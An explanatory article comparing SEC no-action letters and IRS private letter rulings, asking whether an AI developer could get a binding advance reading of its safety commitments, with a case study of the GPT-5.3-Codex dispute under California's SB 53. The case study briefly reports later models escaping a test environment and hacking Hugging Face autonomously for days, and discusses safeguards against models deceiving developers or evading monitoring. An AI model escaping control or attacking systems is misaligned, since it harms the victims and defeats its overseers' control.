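# Advance rulings and no-action letters: can an AI developer get a binding reading of a safety commitment before release?

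## What is an advance ruling, and why would an AI developer want one before release?

An advance ruling is a regulator's written answer, given before a company acts, on how the law applies to facts the company has described. The two best-known American forms are the no-action letter, in which staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) say they would not recommend enforcement if the company acts as described, and the private letter ruling, in which the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applies tax law to one taxpayer's stated facts. Advance rulings differ considerably in how far a company may rely on them if the agency later changes its mind. Each one addresses a single company's plan and arrives while the company can still change it.

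An advance ruling differs from several similar tools. General guidance, such as a published manual, doesn't address any particular company's facts, so each company has to work out for itself which parts apply. A licence is required for an activity to be legal, whereas a company may go ahead without an advance ruling at its own risk. An auditor reports on what a company has done but cannot settle what the law means. A court can, and its judgment outranks any agency letter, but it normally rules only after somebody has acted and somebody else has sued. American federal courts also refuse to answer hypothetical questions.

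### Facts, question, answer

A company that wants an advance ruling, called the requester, states the facts of its plan and asks the agency a legal question about them. Lawyers call these statements of fact representations. The agency answers on the assumption that the representations are true.

Suppose a brewer plans a drink with 0.4 per cent alcohol and asks the tax office whether it counts as "beer" for beer duty. The tax office interprets the word "beer" in the statute and replies that the drink does not qualify, without testing it. If an inspector later measures 0.9 per cent, the letter doesn't help the brewer, because it covers only the drink the brewer described.

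An advance ruling interprets a rule and relies on the requester for the facts. A few lawyers can therefore write one without a laboratory, but it is of little use when the facts are in doubt. Questions of interpretation and fact are not always easy to separate. Whether 300 employees using a new system amounts to "large-scale" use depends partly on what the phrase means and partly on what the employees are doing. But most disputes about a rule contain one question that a careful reader could answer from the text and another that requires measurement.

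### Why the wording of a safety framework now has legal weight

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety frameworks that describe how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from those models. For some years, a company that broke a promise in its framework risked little more than embarrassment. California changed that with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. The state's Attorney General may seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California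 Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

SB 53 largely lets a developer decide what its framework says, and the state can then fine the developer for departing from it. Developers mostly wrote these frameworks as policy documents, with summary tables and illustrative appendices, so loose wording did little harm. Under SB 53, the wording of a bullet point can determine whether a company has broken the law.

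### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute of this kind began within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and carrying out long tasks on a computer. The accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), says OpenAI was treating the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity, which it had done for no earlier model. High is the lower of the two danger levels in OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In cybersecurity it describes a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all three of the company's screening tests. Sam Altman, the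 chief executive, was less guarded in a post that Fortune (2026) reported, calling it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

The framework has a table that lists the risk and the safeguards for each level of capability. Under one entry for High cybersecurity capability, the company must "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", and an appendix describes the kinds of safeguards. Misalignment safeguards protect against the model itself deceiving its developers, sabotaging their work or escaping their control. The table lists safeguards against malicious users separately.

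The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied this and pointed to a note in the system card. In the note, OpenAI wrote, "We recently realized that the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous," and said it had meant the requirement to apply "when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy". Long-range autonomy is the framework's term for the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, long enough for a cyberattack, for example, without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and concluded that the misalignment safeguards were not required.

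OpenAI based its defence on the meaning of the clause and the limits of the model. It did not argue that it had met the standard anyway. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the monitoring looked at activity after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for the report on internal deployment risks that the framework calls for.

### What the clause means

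The disputed bullet contains no condition about autonomy. It does limit scale and place, and the misuse bullet beside it covers only external deployment, so whoever drafted the table knew how to write a limit into that column. OpenAI relied on words from the column to the left, which describes the risk. There it had written that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

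OpenAI reads that condition as applying to the safeguard as well as the risk. This is reasonable, since the column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and elsewhere in the framework OpenAI describes choosing safeguards by first working out how a harm could plausibly occur in the deployment at hand. If the harm requires autonomy and the model has none, the safeguard serves no purpose.

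The trouble is that a second table in the same document has a separate row for long-range autonomy. That row requires a misalignment safeguards report if the model also has High capability in any tracked category, including cybersecurity. The cybersecurity bullet adds rather little to this row on OpenAI's reading, whereas on the Midas Project's reading it also covers a model that is dangerous at hacking but whose autonomy nobody has established.

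Several outside readers took the Midas Project's side. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote of the wording that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, also lists the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong from April 2025, may be better evidence because nobody yet had a stake in the answer. Its summary gives misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment as a consequence of High cybersecurity capability, but qualifies this with "probably". The plain wording favours the Midas Project, but that "probably" suggests that OpenAI did not invent the doubt ten months later.

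The two readings differ less than the dispute suggests. The appendix that the clause cites lists claims OpenAI could use to show that a misaligned model would do no severe harm. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", for which OpenAI suggests long-range autonomy evaluations as evidence. So even if the Midas Project is right, OpenAI could perhaps have met the requirement by demonstrating that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long. The readings lead to different results when nobody can demonstrate whether the model could. In that case, OpenAI has failed to meet its commitment under the Midas Project's reading, while under OpenAI's reading the commitment never applied.

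### Whether the model had the capability

Nobody could demonstrate whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no long-range autonomy on these proxies, and that internal experts had confirmed this, including the Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI leaders that oversees the framework. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

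Other results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on emulated computer networks at least once in 16 attempts, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI interpreted the runs as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, found that the model was still producing new results on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours and 50 million tokens (the word fragments such models read and write). But it solved none of a group of multi-stage scenarios from the security firm Irregular that required planning and recovery when something went wrong.

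OpenAI also used a different standard of proof for each capability. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule the capability out, but as falling short in autonomy because it had not found the capability. The framework permits this by leaving such decisions to a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", but outsiders cannot check the result.

A regulator could have decided what the clause meant by reading the framework and hearing an afternoon of argument, but deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy would have required a test that OpenAI itself lacked.

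### Which document binds, and what officials have done

The disputed clause may not be part of the legally binding text. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI designates that document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under the California law. Its tier for comparable hacking ability repeats the older definition of High almost word for word, but the table of tiers attaches no misalignment safeguards to it. If the governance framework already had this status in February, the allegation would have to rest on its looser terms or on SB 53's ban on misleading statements. By Gallagher's account, Anthropic did something similar shortly before the law took effect, publishing a thinner document for legal compliance and keeping its more detailed policy voluntary.

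The Attorney General's office has not publicly resolved any of this. In February a representative told Nolan that the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Then a much larger incident drew the office's attention. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two later models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The models worked on their own for days, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). That would seem to satisfy even OpenAI's reading of the clause. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

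The state opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued in mid-November. The announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) ties the case to the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 did not cover that attack, as Pho (2026) reported in September in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The complaint contains only the state's allegations, and by early December 2026 no court or agency was known to have ruled on what the February clause meant.

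OpenAI had promised in the system card to make its meaning explicit in later versions. In August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to bring its newer safeguards together. In September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that protection against misaligned actions must cover internal development as well as release. That statement concerned a model at the higher "Critical" level and did not change the rule for High models.

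### What a ruling would have been worth

If OpenAI had been able to ask in advance whether autonomy was a condition of the clause, a yes would have ruled out the Midas Project's reading before anyone made an accusation, and a no would have left time to build the safeguards, keep the model out of wide internal use or publish an amended clause. OpenAI would have had to ask early, because the clause concerns large-scale use inside the company, and the system card lists GPT-5.3-Codex as already deployed internally on the day of its public release.

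An AI developer may need a ruling less than a taxpayer, who cannot rewrite the tax code, because it can amend its own commitments. OpenAI, for example, could have rewritten its bullet point. Johnston described SB 53 as asking for little more than a plan of the company's choosing, which the company may change as needed but not violate or lie about. If a company spots an ambiguity in its plan, an amendment is probably quicker than any ruling. But an amendment gives no assurance about how the Attorney General will read the new wording, and it cannot repair conduct that has already happened under the old wording. Gallagher complains that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a model is released.

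## How does an SEC no-action letter work, and how far does it protect the requester?

In securities law, a company can put a question like OpenAI's to the SEC before it acts. Smith (1970), then an SEC commissioner, writes in *The Freedom of Information Act and the Agencies* that SEC staff began answering such questions early in the agency's history, when the securities statutes were new and broadly worded and people who wanted to comply needed guidance. Staff lawyers in the SEC's divisions give these assurances by letter, but the commissioners who head the agency decide whether to bring a case, and they see very few of the letters.

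### One letter from request to reply

In 2008 the TCW Group, an investment firm, wanted its subsidiaries to give clients charts of the holdings that had most raised or lowered an account's performance. An SEC rule treated an adviser's advertisement as fraudulent if it referred to past recommendations that had made money, presumably because any adviser can find a few. The rule allowed an advertisement that listed every recommendation from the past year, or offered to provide such a list, but TCW wanted to show only a selection.

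TCW asked the SEC's Division of Investment Management for an assurance that it would not recommend enforcement. *Oversight of and Compliance With Conditions and Representations Related to Exemptive Orders* (2011), a report by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, summarises the exchange. TCW represented that each chart would show at least ten holdings, with as many losers as winners. It also said that the calculation would consistently take account of every holding's weight, and that the layout and number of holdings would not change between periods. The staff agreed on 7 November 2008, on the basis of those representations.

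The staff in effect accepted TCW's conditions in place of the full list that the rule required. They did not change the rule or certify any chart. If a subsidiary later showed six winners and four losers, the letter would not cover that chart, and the subsidiary would have to defend it under the rule itself.

### What a request must contain

Anyone planning an actual transaction can request a no-action letter. In the 1960s most requesters were shareholders who wanted to sell stock. The recipients listed in the SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters* include stock exchanges, brokers, trade associations and Maine's securities regulator. As Lockhart pointed out in *SEC No-Action Letters* (1972), no statute or regulation obliges the staff to reply.

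The Commission laid down rules for requests in January 1971, in Release 33-5127, and restated them in the SEC's *Procedures Applicable to Requests for No-Action and Interpretive Letters* (1980), also known as Release 33-6269. The requester must:

- cite the specific subsection of the statute;
- name every company and person involved;
- give all the facts needed to reach a conclusion, concisely;
- keep to the situation at hand, without trying to cover every case that might arise later;
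- explain why there seems to be a problem, and give an opinion on the answer and the basis for it;
- put any request for confidential treatment, with reasons, in a separate letter.

The Division of Trading and Markets gives almost the same list today. It also encourages requesters to research the law first and include their findings, so the requester does much of the legal work. Lockhart found that experienced securities lawyers sometimes set out the facts, argued for an answer and asked the staff to concur. Some staff suspected that other lawyers held back their reasoning to avoid drawing attention to a weak point.

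Because of the naming rule, a company cannot ask for the staff's view anonymously in writing. But it may be able to withdraw its request. Under the publication rule that the Commission proposed in July 1970, a requester who was refused confidentiality would have 30 days to withdraw the letter. The staff would still know about the plan, but Smith explained that they would give no answer and would keep the request in their non-public files.

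Requesters could also withdraw a request and submit a smaller one. In one case Lockhart describes, the Commission rejected a request to sell 692,050 shares, more than a fifth of a company's stock, but indicated that the answer would be yes if the applicant withdrew the request and asked about 100,000 shares instead.

### Questions the staff refuse

The SEC's *Procedures Utilized by the Division of Corporation Finance for Rendering Informal Advice* (Release 33-6253, October 1980) lists ten matters on which the division, which handles company disclosures and share offerings, would normally give no view. The division gave three kinds of reason: it might be unable to verify the facts, other people might apply its answer to different facts, or policy might require silence.

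The division declined to answer hypothetical questions or to say whether unusual investments such as gems, rare books and master recordings counted as securities. It also mostly left people to rely on a safe harbour where the Commission had already written one. A safe harbour is a rule that protects conduct meeting stated conditions.

The refusal that matters most for an AI developer concerns "affiliate or control status". A person who controls a company faces tighter limits on selling its stock than an ordinary shareholder. Whether someone has control depends on all the relationships between that person, the company and its other powerful shareholders, and the division regarded this as a question of fact that it was in no position to resolve. An archived copy of the SEC's *Corporation Finance Submission Form for No-Action, Interpretive and Exemptive Letters* shows that the division was still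 refusing such questions in January 2017.

On that approach, staff would probably have declined to say whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

### How the staff answer

Lockhart followed requests through the Division of Corporation Finance in the late 1960s. A senior lawyer assigned each one to a staff attorney, who looked for missing facts, searched the SEC's files on the company and drafted a reply. One of two Assistant Chief Counsel then reviewed the draft. By Lockhart's account, these reviewers reversed the attorney's conclusion in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, although the attorneys put the figure at under 5 per cent.

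The staff seldom asked for proof. They compared the request with what the SEC already had on file and sometimes asked for a doctor's certificate or a cancelled cheque. A disappointed requester could ask the staff to take the matter to the Commission, but they wrote up both sides and usually advised the commissioners against a hearing.

The staff's replies, already brief, have become shorter. At first the staff recited the facts and stated a conclusion, usually without giving reasons. In the October 1980 release, the division announced that it would stop reciting the facts, except in letters about shareholder proposals. It would instead write its position on the last page of the incoming letter or on a separate attached page. The requester's own description of the plan therefore became the record of what the staff had cleared, which is a good reason to draft it carefully.

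### What the staff promise

A requester with a no-action letter knows what one division will recommend on enforcement, but has no assurance that its conduct is lawful. In a 2008 letter to the electronics company ViewSonic, the SEC staff gave their position on enforcement and added that the response "does not express any legal conclusion on the question presented". They also warned that different facts might lead to a different answer.

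Under the Commission's rule on informal advice, 17 CFR 202.1(d), the public may rely on a statement by a division's director or certain other senior officials as the view of that division, but staff opinions are not an official expression of the Commission's views. In a 1976 release, the Commission said that it was not bound by no-action letters, that the letters were not rulings on law or fact, and that they were not meant to affect the rights of private persons. The SEC's *Staff Guidance* (2024) repeats that staff interpretations "are not legally binding". Many courts nonetheless accept the letters as definitive readings of the law, according to *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters* (Nagy, 1998).

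In practice, the assurance has been more reliable than these disclaimers suggest. An internal memo from December 1977, quoted by the SEC Office of Inspector General, called it "very unlikely, as a practical matter" that the Commission would sue where the division had taken a no-action position. Lockhart wrote that the Commission treated the letters as binding, but that no court had settled whether they created an estoppel, a legal bar that would stop the agency from going back on an assurance someone had relied on.

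It is harder to establish whether the SEC has ever sued a requester who kept to the terms of its letter. Lockhart describes no such suit, and the 1977 memo suggests that staff did not expect one. This evidence concerns SEC practice in the 1960s and 1970s, and it does not show that a suit has never happened. Nothing in the Commission's rule or its 1976 release would prevent one.

Asking for a letter can also hurt the requester. Lockhart reports a staff attorney's view that when a man named Wolfson was prosecuted, his disregard of an unfavourable staff letter may have helped to show that he broke the law wilfully.

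### Interpretive letters and exemptive orders

An interpretive letter is one of two other kinds of individual answer the SEC gives. In it, staff explain what a specific statute or rule means when applied to actual facts. This resembles what an AI developer with an ambiguous commitment would want, but the letter is only the staff's view, and Smith noted that the Commission regarded both interpretive and no-action letters as open to reconsideration.

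Interpretive and no-action letters are also hard to tell apart. George Michaely, a former chief counsel of the Division of Corporation Finance, told Lockhart that readers often could not tell whether the staff had interpreted the law or merely decided not to enforce it. The staff member who wrote the letter was not always sure either. A favourable no-action letter may therefore reflect sympathy for the requester or the small size of the transaction, and it can be poor evidence of what the law means.

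An exemptive order is much stronger than a no-action letter because it releases the requester from a legal requirement. Several statutes let the Commission grant one, generally if the exemption serves the public interest and is consistent with protecting investors. The Commission can delegate this power to its divisions. For example, one group of investment funds asked to pay out long-term capital gains as often as monthly, although the law generally allowed only one such payment every twelve months. In return, the funds agreed to conditions including compliance reviews and extra disclosures to shareholders.

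The 1977 memo distinguishes an exemption from a no-action position. If the facts are accurate and complete, an exemption prevents the Commission from suing under the rule in question, and people also understood it to block private suits, at least in practice. A no-action position only prevents the division from recommending a case. The memo nevertheless describes the difference in benefit as one that "may be more apparent than real", since the Commission was so unlikely to act against its staff's advice.

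Under the Securities Act of 1933, which governs the sale of new securities, the Commission can grant exemptions only by rule or regulation, not by exemptive order. A shareholder who wants an individual answer about selling unregistered stock can therefore get only a staff letter.

### How a requester loses protection

Requesters probably lose protection most often by departing from the facts in their request. SEC staff call the letters "self-executing", meaning that a letter stops applying once the facts or the requester's conduct no longer match it, even if nobody withdraws it. The same is true if the request left out something material. Lockhart found that enforcement staff treated a letter as a bar to investigation only after they had established that the sale matched the requester's account.

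Between January 2008 and March 2010, SEC examiners completed 4,771 examinations of regulated firms, and 477 of the resulting reports discussed whether a firm had kept to the terms of an exemptive order or no-action letter. The SEC Office of Inspector General read 72 of those reports and found compliance deficiencies in 44. It chose the 72 by judgement rather than at random and counted orders and letters together, so the figures don't give a failure rate for no-action letters. They do show that firms often depart from what they told the SEC.

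In one of these cases, a group of funds was lending out securities, relying on a 1996 order and some earlier no-action letters. The funds had decided on their own that these documents still covered them, but the examiners doubted it because the details of the lending no longer seemed to match those in the documents. An AI developer that updates its models every few weeks could easily make the same mistake.

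The divisions that issue the letters mostly don't check whether requesters follow them. They told the office that they relied on the SEC's examiners, and the Division of Corporation Finance had no power to examine companies. The examiners' database did not record which letter a firm had failed to follow. So a requester could fall outside its letter for years before anyone, including the requester, noticed.

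A requester whose conduct falls outside its no-action letter has not necessarily broken the law. It is in the same position as if it had no letter, and examiners then consider whether the conduct was a violation. The consequences are usually harsher for a firm that breaches the conditions of an exemptive order, because the order allowed something the law otherwise prohibited.

Protection can also end while the facts stay the same. Some letters expire, such as one to Paxos Trust Company in 2019 that the Division of Trading and Markets lists as "Time Limited". The division also lists the withdrawal of a no-action position for the trading network OnTrade on 11 January 2006, though this may have been a replacement, since a letter to OnTrade has the same date. The Commission warned in October 1970 that staff responses were "subject to reconsideration". It did not explain in either of its 1980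 releases whether a reversal could apply to past conduct.

### The 1970 study

Much of what outsiders know about how the staff decided these requests comes from a study by Lockhart, a law professor at the University of Utah, for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. He interviewed SEC officials, sampled letters from 1969 and read a year of Commission minutes. He also sent a questionnaire to 43 staff attorneys, but only ten replied, so his figures on how attorneys reached their decisions are less reliable than those he took from the files.

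The Division of Corporation Finance was issuing about 5,000 letters a year in 1968, roughly 80 per cent of the SEC's total. Most concerned whether shareholders who had bought stock privately could resell it to the public without registration. They generally could only if they had not bought it "with a view to" distributing it, so the staff had to judge what a shareholder had intended, often years earlier. A shareholder who wanted to sell early had to show an unforeseen change of circumstances, such as a divorce, an illness or the loss of a job. Many brokers refused to sell without a letter because they feared punishment for handling an illegal sale.

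The staff turned down about 40 per cent of requests in one sample of 351 letters. About half of the favourable replies and 70 per cent of the unfavourable ones took a month or less. The Commission itself considered only 45 requests in the year to May 1968 and overruled the staff in four.

Lockhart admired the speed and accessibility of the process but found the decisions hard to predict. The attorneys who answered his questionnaire reported that discretionary factors decided around 40 per cent of cases. A pending investigation of the company usually led to a refusal without explanation, even if the requester did not appear to be involved. Two applicants both seem to have cited an unexpected dismissal from their jobs. The staff let one sell 225,000 shares, including some held for only 14 and a half months, but refused to let the other sell about 5,000 shares held for roughly 16 months. The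 staff gave no reason in either letter.

In June 1970 the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted recommendations based on the study, in *SEC No-Action Letters Under Section 4 of the Securities Act of 1933*. The Conference urged the SEC to turn its working interpretations into rules, consider dropping routine letters, and publish the rest with facts and reasons. Malcolm Mason objected in a separate statement that staff who had to write for the public record would "no longer dare to give the quick and informal advice" that made the letters useful.

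The SEC took much of the advice. It began publishing the letters in 1970, and in 1972 it adopted Rule 144, which replaced much of the inquiry into shareholders' intentions with objective conditions for resale. The staff then stopped giving no-action letters on the resale of stock bought after the rule took effect. By 1980 the Division of Corporation Finance reported issuing more than 1,000 no-action and interpretive letters a year. That was apparently far fewer than in 1968, and Rule 144 probably caused much of the drop. The SEC followed the recommendation on reasons less closely. In 1980 the division shortened its replies, citing a heavier workload and a shortage of attorneys.

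## How does an IRS private letter ruling work, and when can the IRS take it back?

A taxpayer can ordinarily rely on a private letter ruling, which makes it a stronger assurance than an SEC no-action letter. The IRS republishes its rules for these rulings every year. The current version, Revenue Procedure 2026-1, appeared in the *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025) and took effect on 29 December 2025.

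Lawyers in the IRS's Office of Chief Counsel write private letter rulings, but examiners elsewhere in the agency audit tax returns. A taxpayer therefore needs a ruling that the examiners will respect.

### From first meeting to signed ruling

A taxpayer can start with a pre-submission conference, in person or by telephone. IRS lawyers hold one only if they have time, the taxpayer identifies itself and intends to apply, and the IRS ordinarily rules on the question. They generally want to see a draft of the request first. Nothing they say at the conference binds the IRS. The conference also carries some risk, because if the taxpayer then decides not to apply, the lawyers may send their views on the issue to the examiners responsible for its returns.

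The request must set out every fact about the transaction, including the business reasons for it, and attach the relevant contracts. It must also explain how the facts bear on the question, give the taxpayer's own view of the answer, and disclose whether the IRS is already examining the same issue in one of the taxpayer's returns. The IRS strongly encourages taxpayers to point out any legal authority against their position. In difficult cases it may ask for this, and may refuse to rule if the taxpayer doesn't comply.

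The taxpayer also declares, under penalties of perjury, that to the best of its knowledge the request contains all the relevant facts and that they are "true, correct, and complete". Its lawyer cannot sign the declaration. If the taxpayer is a company, an officer must sign who knows the facts personally and whose duties go beyond obtaining the ruling.

A standard request costs $43,700. Taxpayers with gross income below $10 million pay $9,775, and those below $400,000 pay $3,450. The IRS estimates that the paperwork takes 80 hours on average. Neither the fee nor the paperwork would be much of a burden for a frontier developer.

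Within 21 days of a request reaching the right branch, a lawyer there contacts the taxpayer and says, if possible, whether they will recommend the ruling the taxpayer wants. The lawyer may suggest minor changes to the transaction that would produce a favourable ruling, but won't redesign it. The IRS handles requests in the order they arrive and rarely expedites one. A closing date set by the taxpayer is not a good enough reason to do so, and a product launch date presumably wouldn't be either.

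A taxpayer facing an unfavourable answer has a right to one conference, attended by someone with the authority to sign the ruling. IRS lawyers explain their tentative decision and their reasons. Nobody may record the meeting, and the taxpayer has no right of appeal to a more senior official. If the lawyers still intend to rule against the taxpayer, they notify it and give it ten days to withdraw the request. If it does not withdraw, they issue the adverse ruling.

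A taxpayer may withdraw its request at any time before the IRS signs the ruling, but the agency keeps the papers, and its lawyers generally notify the examiners and may add their own views. They generally skip the notice only if the taxpayer states in writing that it is abandoning the transaction, or if they had not yet formed an adverse opinion. A company can still go ahead with the transaction after withdrawing, but the examiner will probably know about the disagreement.

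### What the IRS checks on audit

A taxpayer that has carried out the transaction must attach the ruling to its tax return, or give the ruling's date and number if it files electronically. An examiner who audits the return then has to establish:

- whether the return properly reflects the ruling's conclusions;
- whether the taxpayer's representations accurately stated the controlling facts, meaning those on which the answer depends;
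- whether the taxpayer carried out the transaction substantially as it had proposed;
- whether the law changed in the meantime.

The word "substantially" allows small departures from the plan, though the IRS doesn't say how small. A taxpayer can help clarify which facts matter by adding a summary of the facts it believes are controlling. If the IRS lawyers accept the summary, they base the ruling on it and ordinarily include it in the text.

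An examiner who thinks a ruling should be revoked or modified must send that recommendation to the Chief Counsel's lawyers before taking any further action. Otherwise, examiners should apply the ruling as it stands.

### When a revocation reaches back

The IRS can revoke a ruling that it finds to be wrong or that no longer matches its current views, either by letter to the taxpayer or by publishing a new position. A new statute, tax treaty, final or temporary regulation, or Supreme Court decision can also override a ruling, but a proposed regulation does not affect it.

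By default, a revocation applies to every open tax year, meaning any year for which the IRS can still assess more tax. A company could therefore owe tax on a transaction that the IRS had cleared years earlier. Section 7805(b) of the tax code allows, but does not require, the IRS to limit a revocation to the future. The IRS explains in the revenue procedure how it will generally use this power.

The IRS will revoke a private letter ruling retroactively if the taxpayer misstated or left out controlling facts, or if the facts at the time of the transaction were materially different from those in the ruling. It will do the same if the ruling covers a continuing activity and the controlling facts change. None of these grounds requires bad faith, so a taxpayer can lose the ruling's protection through an honest mistake. The IRS does not define "materially", but a difference is presumably material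 if it could have changed the ruling.

If the facts were right and the IRS has changed its mind, it generally revokes the ruling only for the future, provided that:

1. the applicable law has not changed;
2. the agency originally issued the ruling for a proposed transaction;
3. the taxpayer relied on the ruling in good faith and would suffer from a retroactive revocation.

Under the second condition, a taxpayer that completes a transaction before its ruling arrives has no protection against retroactive revocation because, in the IRS's view, it didn't rely on a ruling when it acted. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that deployed a model while its request was pending would take the same risk.

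For a continuing activity, a ruling normally protects the taxpayer from the time it is issued until it is revoked. Suppose a taxpayer starts receiving regular payments in 2023, gets a ruling in 2024 that they are not taxable, and loses the ruling in 2027 because the IRS has changed its view. The taxpayer would ordinarily owe no tax on payments received between the ruling and the revocation, but the ruling would not protect earlier or later payments.

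The words "generally" and "ordinarily" appear throughout these rules and give the IRS some freedom to depart from them. A taxpayer can formally ask the agency to apply a revocation only to the future and can have a conference about it. Courts also sometimes limit this discretion, as in *IBM v. United States* in the 1960s. The IRS never refunds the fee for a ruling it later revokes.

### Two revocations

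On 6 June 2019 the IRS issued a ruling on whether a taxpayer could gain additional investment credits for energy property, under section 48 of the tax code, by changing an accounting method. The IRS (2026) revoked that ruling in a letter dated 4 February 2026, which it published in May with the taxpayer's name removed.

The agency explained only that it was "reconsidering its position" and that revocation was therefore proper. It did not accuse the taxpayer of misstating anything, point to a change in the law, or say that the 2019 answer was wrong. The explanation was still sufficient, because the IRS may revoke any ruling that does not match its current views.

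The agency then decided that the revocation would not apply retroactively. It noted that a revocation applies to all open years unless the agency limits it under section 7805(b), and it listed the three conditions for that relief, but it did not discuss how the taxpayer met each one. The taxpayer should therefore be safe for what it had already done in reliance on the ruling, but it can no longer rely on the ruling for anything new.

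The IRS revoked the ruling after more than six and a half years without giving the taxpayer an explanation. Under Revenue Procedure 2026-1, the IRS has to explain a revocation only if it is retroactive, and fraud cases are exempt even from that. A ruling can protect a company's past conduct, but a company that builds a long-term plan on one still needs to be able to change course.

The IRS (2019) treated another taxpayer much more harshly. In July 2016 it had granted that taxpayer 120 extra days to make a tax election. The request had falsely stated that no affected return was under examination, before the agency's appeals office or in a federal court. The dispute had ended in a Tax Court settlement. In March 2019 the IRS revoked the ruling retroactively and declined to limit the effect, though it allowed the taxpayer to apply again.

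The false statement concerned the taxpayer's dealings with the government, so the IRS could presumably have checked it against its own files, but the taxpayer still lost the ruling's protection. A requester bears the risk of an inaccurate representation even when the agency is well placed to spot it.

### Closing agreements

A taxpayer that wants more certainty can ask for a closing agreement under section 7121 of the tax code, which is a final agreement with the IRS on a specific issue or liability. The IRS can reopen one only by showing fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact, so it can't do so just because its view has changed.

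A taxpayer can request a closing agreement with a letter ruling or instead of one, and the standard fee for an agreement on its own is also $43,700. The IRS may agree if there is an advantage in settling the matter permanently, or if the taxpayer shows good reasons and the government's interests would not suffer. It can also require a closing agreement before issuing a ruling. The taxpayer is then bound too, which may be unwelcome if it hopes for a better answer later.

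The table compares the protection with that of an SEC no-action letter.

| | SEC no-action letter | Private letter ruling | Closing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the requester gets | A staff position on enforcement | The tax law applied to its facts | A final settlement of an issue or liability |
| Who must respect it | Not the Commission, though it rarely departs from the staff's position | IRS examiners, unless the Chief Counsel's lawyers revoke it | The IRS and the taxpayer |
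| If the facts were wrong | The letter does not apply | The IRS revokes it retroactively | The IRS can reopen it if the taxpayer misrepresented a material fact |
| If the agency changes its mind | Staff can reconsider, with no clear rule about past conduct | The IRS generally revokes it only for the future | It stands |

IRS private letter rulings and SEC no-action letters probably differ less in practice than on paper. The main advantage of the tax ruling is that a company can read in advance what will happen if the IRS changes its position, whereas a company requesting an SEC letter has to rely on the agency's unwritten custom.

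### Questions the IRS will not answer

The IRS publishes a "no-rule" list of questions it declines to answer, currently Revenue Procedure 2026-3, and a separate list for international tax (IRS, 2026). It will never rule on some questions and will not "ordinarily" rule on others, for which the taxpayer must show unique and compelling reasons. The list also includes topics the IRS is still studying and requests for which it has created an automatic approval procedure.

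Many of the entries are questions of fact. The IRS will not say whether an employee's pay is reasonable, whether a house is somebody's principal residence, or whether a swimming pool is primarily for medical care. It also will not decide whether a taxpayer acted with "good faith" or "due diligence" under the code's procedural rules, or apply similar terms that require a factual determination. Safety frameworks also use many terms that require this kind of determination.

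In several entries, however, the agency separates the law from the facts and answers the legal part:

- It won't decide whether a company had a genuine business purpose for splitting off a subsidiary, but it will rule on a legal issue about that requirement if the issue is "not inherently factual in nature".
- It won't say whether a charity's new activities would endanger its tax exemption, but it will generally say whether those activities would further an exempt purpose.
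- It won't determine whether a taxpayer is carrying on a trade or business, but it can accept the taxpayer's representation that it is and rule on a question that depends on it.

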